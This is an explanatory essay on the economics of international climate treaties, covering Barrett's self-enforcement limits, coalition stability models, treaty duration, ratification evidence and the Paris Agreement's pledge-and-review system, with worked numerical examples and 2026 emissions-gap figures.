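Barrett (1999), in *A Theory of Full International Cooperation*, presents this as a formal proof of the economist Mancur Olson's conjecture that only a small number of countries can sustain full cooperation. The limit depends on the problem. It is two countries when g = 3 and h = 4, but 150 when g = 1 and h = 149. In the second case, though, each of the 150 countries pays 149 to receive 150, a net gain of 1. If the cost fell to 50, each country would gain a net 100 if all 150 cooperated, but at most 51 countries could sustain full cooperation. As in the participation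 game, large groups can cooperate fully only when they gain little from it.

The same reasoning undermines the grim threat in the running example, where countries choose how much to abate. Suppose the country that cheated makes amends by abating its usual 20, while the other 19 all cut back by the same amount. If those 19 abate 18 each, they each get 200, the same as they would get by forgiving, so they would not agree to cut further. But a country that kept cheating while the others abated 18 each would get 342.5 in every period, far more than the 200 it gets by complying. With the same payoff formula and fewer countries, this kind of punishment can sustain the joint optimum among at most four.

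In another case in Barrett's FAO report, every unit of abatement costs the same and further abatement becomes less valuable as the total rises. For one set of values, up to 67 countries can sustain full cooperation. When the unit cost falls by about a third, the limit rises to 102, but the gains from cooperation for a given number of countries fall by more than half. Both limits assume that countries barely discount the future. The calculation doesn't cover what happens above the limit, where countries might still cooperate partially.

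### Who has to agree to forgive?

Barrett's limit depends on a strict standard for what counts as renegotiation-proof. *Renegotiation-Proof Climate Agreements with Full Participation* (Asheim and Holtsmark, 2009) uses a weaker standard and finds that a fully efficient climate treaty can always meet it if countries are patient enough and can choose any level of emissions. On this view, countries need not choose between deep cuts by a few members and shallow cuts by many.

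A punishment is weakly renegotiation-proof if at least one country would lose by cancelling it. In the running example, one such punishment has only ten of the other countries drop to 1 for a single period after a breach, while the cheat and the remaining nine keep abating 20. Total abatement is then 210. Each of the ten punishers gets 209.5, more than the 200 it would get if everyone forgave the cheat, so it would lose by cancelling the punishment. The cheat gets 10. It gained 180.5 by cheating and now loses 190, so it does not gain overall if δ is at least 0.95. Any country that abates less than it should during the punishment faces the same penalty.

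But the nine bystanders also get only 10 each and would gladly resume cooperation. Barrett considered punishments by only some of the countries and rejected them for this reason. He also found that, in his model, letting the innocent countries pay one another does not raise the limit. In the running example, the 19 innocent countries together get 2,185 during the punishment and would get 3,800 by forgiving, so the bystanders could afford to pay the punishers to forgive.

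So the disagreement is mainly about how easily countries can strike a deal. If forgiveness needs everyone's consent and side payments are difficult, ten countries that profit from the punishment can keep it going, and large treaties become possible. If countries can readily strike a deal, Barrett's stricter condition is the better guide. His limit is not a general law of repeated games, and it doesn't describe how people behave in the laboratory very well. *The Theory of Full International Cooperation* (2004), a working paper from the Norwegian climate research centre CICERO, reports an experiment designed to match his assumptions as closely as possible. The experiment tested two predictions, including that the number of cooperators does not depend on the size of the group, and found very limited support for either.

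### Why Barrett finds that the two tests agree

Barrett also turned his contribute-or-not model into a participation game, in which members always comply. Members contribute only if their number times g is greater than h, because otherwise they would not gain by it. For all N countries to stay, the departure of one must make the other N − 1 stop contributing. That requires (N − 1)g ≤ h, which is the same limit as before, N ≤ 1 + h/g. In both games, the limit depends on whether the other countries would do better by continuing to contribute after one stops.

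This supports Barrett's view that a punishment strong enough to deter countries from staying out of a treaty will also deter them from breaking it. Smaller breaches need only smaller punishments, which countries are more likely to believe will be carried out.

Barrett applied this result to a debate over why states comply with treaties. Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes had observed that states nearly always comply, although few treaties provide for sanctions, and inferred that a norm of compliance is the reason. George Downs and two colleagues replied that states comply because their treaties require so little. Barrett assumed for the sake of argument that the norm is perfectly effective, and his participation game still produced the same limit. He concluded that the norm adds no cooperation and that a good compliance record is no evidence that treaties achieve much. Stopping countries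 from staying out or insisting on weak obligations is harder than getting members to comply.

The two tests match exactly only in special cases. If contributing becomes more rewarding as more countries do it, the repeated game gives a somewhat lower limit than the participation game. The difference is much larger when each unit of abatement costs the same. The participation game then allows no stable treaty, while the repeated game can support full cooperation among dozens of countries because repetition makes larger punishments credible. Still, Barrett's 1994 article bases its pessimistic conclusion on both kinds of game.

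His result also assumes that countries are very patient and see every breach by the next period, so it doesn't address Harstad's concern about slow detection. A government that would never openly refuse to join a treaty may still sign it and then break it if it discounts the future heavily or expects to escape notice for years.

### Investment in green technology

Countries can also make their promises easier to keep by reducing what they would gain from breaking them. A country with plenty of wind and solar power has less reason to burn extra coal. In *Compliance Technology and Self-enforcing Agreements*, Harstad, Lancia and Russo (2019) examined a repeated game in which countries choose both their emissions and their investments in technology. They looked for the best agreement that countries can sustain when they are too impatient to sustain the ideal one.

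In Harstad's version, each period has two stages. Countries first build renewable capacity and then decide how much fossil fuel to burn. They can break the treaty at either stage, so it has to pass two compliance tests. After a breach, all countries go back to acting alone from the next stage on. Let r be the cost of green capacity relative to the harm a country suffers from using less energy. For the ideal agreement to hold, the discount factor δ must be at least r/(1 + 2r) to prevent excess emissions and at least (1 − r)/2 to secure the agreed investment.

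| Relative cost of green capacity (r) | Lowest δ to prevent excess emissions | Lowest δ to secure investment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.14 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.40 | any δ will do |

When green technology is expensive, the main temptation is to emit too much. The best agreement that impatient countries can keep then allows somewhat higher emissions but requires more green investment than those emissions alone would justify. The extra capacity is wasteful in a narrow sense, but it reduces each country's need for fossil fuel and so its temptation to cheat. A government could do this with a lower tax on emissions and a higher subsidy for renewables. The 2019 article finds that countries should invest less than the ideal amount in things that make pollution more attractive, such as adaptation to a warmer climate and "brown" technology like drilling equipment.

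When green technology is cheap, countries are tempted mainly to underinvest in it, and abundant green capacity can strengthen that temptation. Countries that have already built a lot of renewable power would gain little by burning more fossil fuel, even to punish a country that cheats, so a country that skimps on investment can expect only mild retaliation. The remedy is to hold green investment below the level that countries would choose for themselves, so that they remain willing to retaliate. Harstad, Lancia and Russo, in *Policies and Instruments for Self-Enforcing Treaties*, conclude that this may even require a tax on green investment. They also find an advantage in taxing emissions instead of fixing their quantity. Under a tax, firms can react when another country breaks the treaty, which reduces the temptation to break it.

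These results depend on the threat that every country will go back to acting alone, but Barrett expects countries to renegotiate instead of carrying out this threat. His objection applies less to the argument for extra green investment, because that investment lowers the gain from cheating, so a smaller punishment is enough. Limiting cheap green technology, however, makes sense only if countries would actually retaliate by polluting more.

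## Why do real treaties have more members than the basic theory predicts?

Nearly forty countries accepted emission limits under the Kyoto Protocol, and 195 signed the Paris Agreement, yet the participation game with its usual cost and benefit curves allows only three members. Harstad notes that this mismatch has become known as the "Paradox of International Agreements", a name he credits to Kolstad and Toman (2005). Part of the explanation may be that large treaties require little of their members. Many economists, though, think the basic game is wrong to assume that a country expects all the other members to stay after it leaves and only adjust their abatement. In the running example, a country that leaves a treaty among all 20 expects the other 19 to go on abating 19 each, which gives it a payoff of 361.5 instead of 200. If it expected a worse reaction, it might stay.

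### If one exit ends the whole treaty

The most pessimistic expectation in common use about what happens when countries leave a treaty comes from cooperative game theory, which starts from the joint optimum and looks for groups of countries that could do better by breaking away. Chander and Tulkens (2006), in *Cooperation, Stability and Self-Enforcement in International Environmental Agreements*, develop a version called the gamma core. It assumes that if a group breaks away, its members cooperate with one another, while each remaining country acts alone in its own interest. An agreement is in the gamma core if no group of any size would gain by leaving on those terms. An older version assumed that the remaining countries would stop abating altogether. Ray and Vohra (2001), in *Coalitional Power and Public Goods*, reject that assumption because countries would still abate as much as was in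 their own interest.

In the running example, a country that leaves alone gets 19.5 instead of 200. If s countries leave together, each gets 20 − s + s²/2, which rises with the size of the group, to 60 for a group of ten and 181.5 for a group of 19. No group reaches 200, so full cooperation is stable. When countries differ, stability may require side payments that give every possible group at least what it could get by leaving.

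However, the remaining countries may prefer to carry on. Once one country has left, the other 19 get 181.5 each if they keep cooperating and 19.5 if they dissolve the treaty. Each would lose 162 by dissolving it, so Barrett's objection to the grim punishment applies to this threat too. Experience also counts against the assumption that the others would dissolve the treaty, since Kyoto continued after Canada left and Paris continued after both American withdrawals. Chander and Tulkens doubt that Barrett's notion of self-enforcement adds anything to the ideas of efficiency and stability, but the underlying disagreement is about how the remaining members would behave.

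Collapse would be more believable if it followed automatically from the treaty's structure. *Does the grand coalition form?* (Heitzig, 2026) models agreements that rest on earlier ones, such as a global carbon market that links several regional markets. If a regional market breaks up, the global one lapses too, because one of its signatories no longer exists. Heitzig proves that such a global agreement lasts once countries have reached it, however impatient they are and even if a single member can end it. A country that ended only the global agreement would return to the previous arrangement, which left it worse off. A country that wanted to break up one of the smaller agreements could have done so before signing the global one.

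Whether countries always get that far is an open question, since they might keep forming and dissolving smaller agreements forever. The model also allows unlimited side payments. The Paris Agreement works differently from the model, because the other members remain bound when one country withdraws.

### Countries that look further ahead

A more moderate expectation is that if one country left, some but not all of the other members would follow. Economists call countries farsighted if they foresee the whole chain of departures that their exit would cause. Diamantoudi and colleagues use this idea to connect the core approach with the basic participation game.

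If countries can leave the treaty but not come back, a treaty of five is stable. A treaty of three is stable, as before, and a treaty of four is still unstable. So if one member leaves a treaty of five, one of the remaining four will leave as well. The first country to leave then gets 25.5 outside a treaty of three, less than the 27.5 it gets by staying.

The same reasoning works for larger treaties. If s is the largest stable size below k, a country that leaves a treaty of k ends up outside a treaty of s. Staying is at least as good if

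(k − 1)²/2 ≥ s(s − 1)

Starting from three, this gives stable sizes of 5, 8, 12 and 18:

| Members | Member's payoff | Size after the chain of exits | First leaver's payoff | Total abatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 21.5 | 2 | 21.5 | 26 |
| 5 | 27.5 | 3 | 25.5 | 40 |
| 8 | 44 | 5 | 39.5 | 76 |
| 12 | 80 | 8 | 75.5 | 152 |
| 18 | 164 | 12 | 151.5 | 326 |

The next stable size after 18 would be 26, so a treaty among all 20 countries fails. Two countries leave and the other 18 stay. The treaty of 18 still achieves 89 per cent of the possible gain in total payoff, compared with 3 per cent for the treaty of three. Diamantoudi and colleagues likewise find that farsighted agreements can be much larger than those in some earlier models but are not always efficient.

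These large treaties depend on precise expectations about what other members would do. A member of the treaty of 18 stays only because it expects that five others would leave if it did, and it has to trust that they will reason as it does. If it expected only four to follow, it would leave. The theory also doesn't predict which of the five sizes countries would settle on.

Harstad, citing Ray and Vohra, gives the stable sizes as 3, 5, 8, 13 and 20. Ray and Vohra use the same payoffs as the running example, but in their model 13 and 20 are the total numbers of countries in the world for which all join a single agreement. Agreements are binding, and countries outside one agreement can form another, which makes standing alone more attractive. If the world had 12 countries, one that stayed out would expect the other 11 to form treaties of eight and three. It would get 73.5, more than the 72 it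 would get in a treaty of all 12. If only one treaty were possible, it would get 67.5 outside and would join.

With 20 countries, Ray and Vohra predict full cooperation. With 19, one country would stand alone while the others formed treaties of five and 13, and with 21, one would stay out while the other 20 cooperated. These exact numbers shouldn't be taken too seriously. A more robust result is that the world never splits into many blocs. With 100 countries, there would be at most seven, counting any country that stands alone as a bloc. This result assumes that a bloc can never admit new members once it has formed, but real treaties often do.

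### The threat of a short treaty

Members could also respond to a country staying out by changing how long the treaty lasts. Climate treaties usually limit emissions but let each country decide how much to invest in green technology. A country that has already built a lot of wind power can cut its emissions cheaply, so the others will press it to cut more at the next negotiation. Countries that foresee this invest less as the end of a treaty approaches. Economists call this the hold-up problem, and it is a disadvantage of short treaties.

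*Participation and Duration of Environmental Agreements* (Battaglini and Harstad 2012; final version 2016) shows that the hold-up problem can keep a large treaty together. Suppose everyone expects ten countries to join, but one stays out. The other nine can sign a long treaty, which locks in the smaller membership, or a short one, which lets them try again with ten. If they choose the short treaty, they invest little in the meantime (the hold-up problem), and the resulting extra pollution harms the absent country. That country may therefore prefer to join at once, in which case all ten sign a long treaty.

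This works only if the remaining members would really choose the short treaty. They will do so if getting the missing country back is worth a spell of low investment, and one country matters less as the group grows. Let r again be the relative cost of green capacity and δ the discount factor. In Harstad's version, the remaining members choose the short treaty only if the expected membership is no larger than

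1 + 1/(1 − √((r + δ)/(r + 1)))

The short treaty must also hurt the absent country by more than it saves by staying out. If r is greater than δ, this limits the membership to

3 + 2δ/(r − δ)

If r is δ or less, the short treaty hurts so much that this limit disappears. With δ = 0.5, the two limits, rounded down, are:

| Relative cost of green capacity (r) | Limit from the remaining members | Limit from the absent country | Largest treaty |
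|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5 | none | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | none | 6 |
| 0.7 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| 1 | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 12 | 3 | 3 |

When green technology is cheap, countries rely on it heavily, so low investment would deter a country from staying out but also hurt the members. When it is expensive, members readily accept a short treaty, but the absent country loses little. The largest treaties are possible at intermediate costs. The limits are much higher when countries are more patient. With δ = 0.9 and r = 1, they are 40 and 21, enough for all 20 countries. These are only upper limits, and smaller treaties are also possible, so a large one forms only if countries expect it to. Oddly, a treaty that also fixed investment would remove the hold-up problem and bring the limit back to three.

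In their reply under the same main title, *Participation and Duration of Environmental Agreements*, Eichner and Kollenbach point out that green technologies take very different times to build. A large dam takes five to ten years on average and an offshore wind farm between four and 13, but solar and onshore wind can take less than two. They assume that a period lasts five or ten years, so investment in the quick technology pays off while the current treaty is still in force, and countries have no reason to hold back. If the quick technology is cheap enough, countries mostly use that, a short treaty does little harm, and only two or three join. With δ = 0.9 and r = 1 in their formulas, a quick technology that costs the same as the slow one reduces the largest treaty from 21 members to four, and one that costs 40 per cent less reduces it to three. Since solar power has become so cheap, this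 reply seems to weaken the theory as an explanation of current climate treaties.

According to Harstad, Kováč and Schmidt (2021) showed that a treaty can be large even without a hold-up problem if the remaining members cannot sign a one-period agreement. In the running example, suppose that 19 countries find the twentieth missing and must either sign a permanent treaty without it or wait one period with no treaty. The permanent treaty gives each of them 181.5 in every period. Waiting gives each 19.5 for one period and 200 in every period after that, which is better if δ is at least about 0.9. Staying out would then give the twentieth country 19.5 for a period instead of 200, so it joins.

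If the 19 could sign a one-period treaty, they would do so instead, and the free rider would collect 361.5 while they waited for it to join. Both theories therefore work only if the remaining members have no acceptable short-term treaty available. It is not obvious why diplomats who can draft a long treaty could not draft an acceptable short one.

### A price for leaving

Countries may also stay because they would lose something by leaving, such as their reputation. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* works through an example with four countries that join or leave one at a time. Three are vulnerable to pollution and one is not. If leaving brings no loss, every path ends with a treaty between two vulnerable countries. The invulnerable country would gain the most by leaving a treaty of all four, 1.424, so a loss of at least that amount from leaving makes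 the full treaty stable. Total emissions would then be 11.25, compared with 14.4 under a two-country treaty and 15.65 when all act alone.

An exit cost discourages members from leaving but gives other countries no reason to join. If each country considers only its own next step, 81 per cent of the paths still end with a two-country treaty, because a third vulnerable country does not want to join. The full treaty forms only when the invulnerable country moves first. The paper argues that farsighted countries would choose the paths that lead to the full treaty, since with a suitable division of the gains no country would do worse than under a two-country treaty and the three vulnerable countries would do better.

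In the running example, keeping all 20 countries in the treaty would require a reputational loss of 161.5 for any country that left. That is a large loss, given that full cooperation is worth only 200 to each country. A country outside a three-member treaty would still lose 1.5 by joining, however large the penalty for leaving later, and anticipating that penalty might make it even more reluctant to join.

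### What the ratification record shows

All these explanations rest on models, but researchers also have decades of data on which countries ratified which treaties and when. *The Participation Dilemma* (Bellelli, Aftab and Scarpa, 2022) surveys the statistical studies. Some of their results fit the basic theory. A study of 200 agreements found that tighter obligations reduce participation, and another found that abatement costs helped explain which countries joined the Helsinki Protocol on sulphur.

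Other results fit the participation game less well. In that game, joining becomes less attractive as the treaty grows. An outsider loses 1.5 by joining a treaty with three members and 40 by joining one with ten. In the data, however, countries are more likely to ratify when others have done so. By one estimate in the survey, a country's probability of ratifying rises by as much as 80 per cent if all its neighbours ratify. For the Montreal Protocol, Wagner (2016) estimated that countries' influence on one another brought ratification forward by 208 days on average, mostly because of economic ties. This looks more like a coordination game than a prisoners' dilemma. But neighbours often have similar problems and politics, so they may also ratify at the same time without influencing one another. For Kyoto, one study found no significant effect of neighbours, although trading partners' green investment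 projects did matter.

A treaty's design also affects whether countries join. Tight obligations discourage them, but strict monitoring and enforcement do not seem to. Financial and technical assistance makes ratification more likely, which matters because developing countries ratify 43 per cent of the treaties open to them, compared with 57 per cent for high-income countries. In one study, a country's overall level of trade affected ratification only for treaties that restrict trade.

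Regional agreements are also substantially more likely to attract ratifications than global ones. Bellelli and colleagues see this as support for theories in which several smaller treaties achieve more than one large one. Several treaties also achieve more than one in the running example. If the 20 countries formed six treaties of three and one of two, no country would gain by leaving its treaty or moving to another. Total abatement would be 58, more than twice the 26 achieved by a single treaty of three, but still far below the 400 achieved if all 20 cooperated.

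Researchers still cannot tell how much free riding there is, because they have no good measure of how demanding a treaty is. The few studies that compared countries' abatement with what they would have chosen alone disagree about whether treaties increased abatement. Bellelli and colleagues conclude that the evidence is too limited to confirm or refute the theory. So the paradox arises partly from comparing the number of countries that sign a treaty with the models' predictions of how many would abate more because of it.

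### Is free riding the right diagnosis?

The survey also reports that domestic politics affects ratification. Countries where more institutions can block a treaty were less likely to ratify Kyoto, and countries whose constitutions require a parliamentary supermajority ratify fewer treaties in general. Environmental groups make ratification more likely, while industry lobbying has no clear effect. One suggested reason is that industry prefers to fight a treaty later, when governments start to carry it out.

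Elections may help explain why so many countries sign treaties. Battaglini and Harstad (2020), in *The Political Economy of Weak Treaties*, model governments that negotiate with re-election in mind. In their model, these governments tend to agree to more than they otherwise would, but in treaties too weak to ensure full compliance.

Aklin and Mildenberger went much further in *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* (2020). They argued that the evidence for free riding is weak given how influential the idea is, and that conflict within countries over who pays explains climate policy better. Coal companies and their workers lose from strict policies and other groups gain, so policy follows whichever side has more power. As evidence, they pointed out that governments adopt climate policies regardless of what other countries do and whether or not a treaty deals with free riding. They also argued that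 many events that people attribute to free riding, such as a government's refusal to ratify, would look the same if domestic opponents had won.

Kennard and Schnakenberg replied in 2023 that a free rider need not react to other countries at all. In the running example, each country's best choice is to abate 1 whatever the others do, so a government that ignores foreign policies is behaving as the model predicts. It free rides because it doesn't count the benefits of its abatement to the other 19 countries. The model also predicts some unilateral climate policy, since a country acting alone still abates 1.

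This answers the point about unconditional policies but not the complaint that the two theories are hard to tell apart. Both theories can also be true. Suppose lobbying makes every government act as if abatement were worth only half its real benefit to the country. Each would abate 0.5 and get about 9.9. Defeating the lobbies everywhere would raise this payoff to 19.5, while full cooperation would raise it to 200. In this example, domestic reform roughly doubles each country's payoff but leaves most of the possible gain unrealized. But if abatement became so cheap that countries would eliminate nearly all their pollution on their own, domestic opposition would be the main obstacle, and a treaty designed to stop free riding would add little.

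## How much can voluntary pledges achieve?

Under the Paris Agreement, each country sets and publishes its own target for cutting emissions, reports on its progress and answers questions from other governments. It faces no penalty for aiming low or falling short. Diplomats call this pledge and review. Under the Kyoto Protocol, governments negotiated legally binding limits together. Harstad describes Paris as broad but shallow and Kyoto as narrow but deep, because few countries accepted limits under Kyoto but those limits were substantial.

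The designers of the Paris Agreement expected the pledges to grow stronger over time. Countries have to update and strengthen them every five years (Harlan 2026, *U.S. Is an Outlier Among Rich Nations in Slowing Climate Progress*). Governments report on their emissions and policies every two years, experts review the reports, and other governments can ask questions about them. Every five years, before countries prepare their next pledges, a global stocktake compares their combined effort with the agreement's temperature goals.

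A country must submit pledges and reports, but it has no legal duty to reach its target. A committee follows up missing documents, but its rules forbid it to punish countries. The pressure to do more therefore has to come from publicity. A weak pledge exposes a government to criticism from voters, campaigners and other governments, and a government that sees others keeping their pledges may be more willing to raise its own.

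### The case for starting small

Defenders of voluntary pledges point out that governments tried to agree on a binding successor to Kyoto at Copenhagen in 2009 and failed. With pledges, governments don't need to share a motive or a formula. China has its own reasons to burn less coal, since the soot harms its citizens and it wants to export clean technology. Some countries with large forests hope for payments, and other governments want a reputation for leadership.

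Trade negotiations are an encouraging precedent for voluntary pledges. Governments first cut their highest tariffs, which was in their own interest anyway. This strengthened exporters, who lobbied for further cuts, and countries eventually accepted the binding rules of the World Trade Organization. Solar and battery manufacturers might similarly grow and lobby for stronger climate policy. But the analogy is open to Barrett's objection that countries can retaliate against a single trading partner but not against a single polluter. Governments can also learn from one another's experiments, and their pledges give outsiders a first indication of what each is willing to do.

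The political scientist Elinor Ostrom argued that many people are conditional cooperators, who contribute if they trust others to do so too. She had studied fisheries, forests and irrigation systems whose users often managed them well without a central authority. On climate change she favoured a "polycentric" approach, in which cities, regions and countries all act at once and build trust at a smaller scale than a global treaty.

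Conditional cooperation can sustain high effort, but a few free riders can also reduce it. Suppose 19 of the 20 countries in the running example start by abating 10 and then match the average of the other countries in the previous round, while one always abates 1. The 19 take 13 rounds to lose half of their abatement above 1. If five countries always abate 1, the remaining 15 lose more than half in three rounds. It is also unclear whether governments behave this way. Aklin and Mildenberger's finding that governments adopt climate policies regardless of what others do counts against Ostrom's argument too.

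Letting countries choose different targets has a more definite advantage. Suppose ten of the 20 are willing to abate 5 each and the other ten only 2. A treaty among the first ten alone leaves the others at 1, so total abatement is 60. A treaty that requires the same from everyone can get only 2 from each, or 40 in total. If each country abates as much as it is willing to, the total is 70, and both groups are better off than under either of the other treaties. Harstad makes the same point about a treaty with different obligations for eager and reluctant countries. The example assumes how much each country is willing to abate, though, and it is harder to explain why a country would be willing to abate more than 1.

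### Why modest aims can attract more members

In the basic participation game, members choose the abatement that maximises their combined payoff, and only three countries stay in the treaty. Harstad considers less ambitious treaties by supposing that each member maximises its own payoff plus w times the other members' payoffs, where w is a weight between 0 and 1. Setting w = 1 gives the treaty in the basic game, while w = 0 means each country acts alone. He suggests that the change from Kyoto's negotiated limits to pledge and review amounted to lowering w.

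In the running example, each member of a treaty of k countries then abates 1 + w(k − 1). Call the second part x, the amount that a member abates beyond what it would do alone. A country that leaves gives up x and saves x + x²/2 in costs. It loses x in benefits from its own abatement, and each of the other k − 1 members cuts back by w, which costs it another x. Staying pays if

2x ≥ x + x²/2

This means that x can be at most 2. Since x = w(k − 1), the treaty holds together if

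k ≤ 1 + 2/w

Harstad credits this result to Finus and Maus, who published it in 2008 under the title *Modesty May Pay!* For the 20 countries it gives:

| Weight on other members (w) | Largest stable treaty | Each member abates | Total abatement | Member's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 26 | 21.5 |
| 1/2 | 5 | 3 | 30 | 25.5 |
| 1/4 | 9 | 3 | 38 | 33.5 |
| 2/19 | 20 | 3 | 60 | 55.5 |
| 1/20 | 20 | 1.95 | 39 | 37.1 |

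The ambitious treaty requires no more abatement per member than the modest ones. Each member abates 3 both when w = 1, where it takes full account of only two other members, and when w = 2/19, where it takes slight account of 19. Lowering w therefore brings in more countries without reducing each member's abatement until all 20 have joined. Lowering it further then reduces abatement.

With w = 2/19, the countries achieve about a fifth of the possible gain in total payoff, compared with 3 per cent under the treaty of three. But total abatement is still only 60, when the optimum is 400.

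Harstad explains why even a self-interested government might give weight to other countries' payoffs. It may worry that the others will refuse to ratify or comply if its own pledge is too small, so it pledges somewhat more to reduce that risk. If all 20 countries have pledged 3, one that drops to 1 gains 2 as long as the agreement survives, but loses 36 if everyone goes back to acting alone. It will keep its pledge if dropping to 1 would raise the chance of collapse by more than about five percentage points. If all had pledged 20, the chance would have to rise by 50 points for the country to keep its pledge. A small increase in the risk of collapse can therefore support modest pledges but not deep ones.

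This explanation fits the negotiation of a new treaty better than the Paris Agreement today. Other governments don't have to approve a country's pledge, and the agreement has already survived two US withdrawals. A government that sees little risk of the agreement collapsing has little reason to pledge more to prevent it.

### When a smaller, deeper treaty does better

The result also changes if some countries would join whatever the treaty required. Harstad gives the example of EU members, which cannot easily stay out of a treaty that the rest of the EU has joined. Suppose a number of the 20 countries are committed in this way, and that in an ambitious treaty they maximise their joint payoff while the others stay out:

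| Treaty | Total abatement | Payoff of a committed country | Average payoff of all 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious, 5 committed countries | 40 | 27.5 | 36.5 |
| Ambitious, 7 committed countries | 62 | 37.5 | 53.1 |
| Ambitious, 8 committed countries | 76 | 44 | 62.9 |
| Ambitious, 10 committed countries | 110 | 60 | 84.8 |
| Modest, all 20 countries | 60 | 55.5 | 55.5 |

With seven committed countries, the ambitious treaty already cuts slightly more pollution than the modest one. With eight, it is also better for the world on average. The committed countries prefer it only when there are ten of them, because with fewer, each bears too much of the cost of cuts that also benefit the countries outside.

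Harstad uses this reasoning to explain why governments chose Kyoto in the 1990s and Paris twenty years later. In the 1990s there were fewer large emerging economies to attract, and more rich countries were committed to binding limits. By the 2010s emerging economies mattered far more, and some of Kyoto's original members were unwilling to continue. The account is plausible, but it was made to fit two agreements whose outcomes were already known. A simpler explanation is that governments tried to negotiate binding limits again at Copenhagen and failed.

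### Can later rounds raise the pledges?

The model gives a reason to doubt that the five-year cycle will turn modest first pledges into deep cuts, because a small increase in ambition can make countries leave and reduce total abatement. When all 20 countries abate 3, each is just willing to stay. Suppose that at the next round they raise w to 3/19, so that each would abate 4. The limit on membership then falls to 13. If seven countries leave, the remaining 13 abate about 2.9 each, and total abatement across all 20 countries drops from 60 to 45.

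Falling costs allow pledges to rise without this loss. If abatement becomes half as expensive (c = ½), all 20 countries stay and each abates 6 instead of 3. But even without a treaty, each would abate 2 instead of 1. In this model, then, successive pledges can rise only as fast as clean technology gets cheaper, unless leaving the treaty brings some further loss.

Publicity might cause such a loss. Barrett and Dannenberg tested this in the laboratory in *An experimental investigation into 'pledge and review' in climate negotiations* (2016). Groups of players chose a collective target, announced individual pledges and then decided how much to contribute. Some groups also went through a review process. Review raised the targets and pledges but had little effect on contributions, apparently because players could satisfy their reviewers by promising more.

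An experiment of this kind is limited evidence about governments, which deal with one another for decades over many issues and may care more about their standing than laboratory players do. Unlike those players, governments also face industries that lobby against action. Still, the result is a reason not to judge pledge and review by what countries pledge.

### Does high compliance mean that a treaty works?

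If countries usually keep their treaties without being forced to, the lack of penalties in the Paris Agreement matters less. Chayes and Chayes made the best-known case for this view in *The New Sovereignty* (1995). They argued that states mostly negotiate treaties that serve their interests, and that once a rule exists, officials tend to follow it as a matter of course. When a state falls short, the usual reasons are that the treaty is ambiguous, that the government lacks money or skilled staff, or that large changes take time. Sanctions don't fix these problems. Chayes and Chayes instead recommended open reporting, technical help and persuasion, which is much of what the Paris Agreement provides.

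In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom set out the reply that most treaties require little. They measured an agreement's depth by how far it moves states from what they would have done without it. They argued that deeper treaties need stronger enforcement, so good compliance with shallow treaties can't show that states would comply with a deep one without penalties.

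In the running example, the modest treaty of 20 countries produces the record that worried them, with full membership and no violations, although the countries forgo four-fifths of what they could have gained. Harstad's model implies that if a breach would end cooperation, members keep their promises when w is no more than twice the discount factor. The ambitious rule, w = 1, therefore needs a discount factor of at least 0.5. The modest treaty needs only about 0.05, so even a government with almost no interest in the future would comply.

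Countries' progress on their Paris pledges gives some support to both sides. In a summary of the UN's latest assessment, the climate scientist Joeri Rogelj (2026) noted that many countries still need stronger policies to meet their 2030 and 2035 targets. He added that those on track typically have targets much weaker than what current trends would achieve. A country can meet a target like that without changing anything, which is what Downs and his colleagues would expect. The countries that are behind may be free riding, or they may have promised in good faith and run into the practical obstacles that Chayes and Chayes describe.

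Limited capacity probably explains some of the gaps in reporting. By November 2026, countries had submitted 140 of their first two-yearly reports, which were due at the end of 2024, and experts had completed 112 reviews, according to the UNFCCC's draft *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026). More than 50 members had not yet reported. The rules give the poorest countries and small islands more freedom over when to report. Sanctions would not help a ministry that lacks the staff to compile the figures.

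In the repeated game, better reporting supports larger pledges only because other countries respond to a breach by reducing their own contributions. If a breach leads to nothing worse than criticism, better reporting helps only to the extent that governments mind being criticised.

### What the pledges add up to

Participation in Paris remains very broad. According to the same draft from the UNFCCC, the UN's climate convention, 167 parties had submitted new pledges by 18 November 2026. But the pledges fall far short of the agreement's goals. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) calculates that they would reduce global emissions by 11 to 15 per cent between 2025 and 2035, as Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reported. The path that UNEP now considers the best available requires a cut of 45 per cent, with warming peaking at 1.7 to 1.8°C and returning to about 1.5°C by 2100.

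The remaining gap in 2035 is 16 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year, more than a quarter of current emissions. The gap to a path that keeps warming below 2°C is 6 billion tonnes a year. These figures come from UNEP's summary, which Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026) reprints. They assume that countries also carry out their conditional pledges, which many poorer governments have made dependent on foreign money or other help.

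A separate UN study found that 154 countries' pledges would cut emissions by only 6 per cent by 2035, or 9 per cent if the countries also meet their conditional targets. Scientists say a cut of about 60 per cent is needed to limit warming to 1.5°C, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *World's climate pledges would cut emissions a tenth of what's needed*. The two UN estimates use different base years and methods, so their percentages are not directly comparable, but in both, the pledges amount to a third or less of the required cut.

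If countries keep all their pledges, the world will warm by about 2.6°C by 2100, compared with 2.8°C on its current path (ABC News, *UN projections say world is losing ground in fight to curb climate*, 2026). The pledges therefore go only slightly beyond what governments are already doing. *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) gave a lower estimate of warming under the pledges, 2.3 to 2.5°C. UNEP attributes the increase to the American withdrawal and revised figures for past emissions.

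Officials such as Simon Stiell, the UN's climate chief, prefer to compare progress with a world without UN cooperation, which Stiell argues would be heading for well over 4°C of warming. In *Strengthening climate multilateralism for a new era of delivery* (2026), he also notes that renewables supplied more than 85 per cent of the power capacity added in the previous year. Emissions growth has slowed, from an average of 1.7 per cent a year between 1990 and 2015 to 0.8 per cent a year since 2016, according to Carbon Brief.

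It is much harder to establish how much of this is due to the Paris Agreement. Stiell says more than 90 per cent of new renewable projects now produce electricity more cheaply than their fossil fuel equivalents. Many countries would therefore build them without a treaty. The agreement may have helped to bring those costs down by persuading investors that demand would last. But the fall in projected warming from 4°C to 2.6°C reflects everything that has changed since the earlier projections, including technology and domestic politics, and those earlier projections may have been too high.

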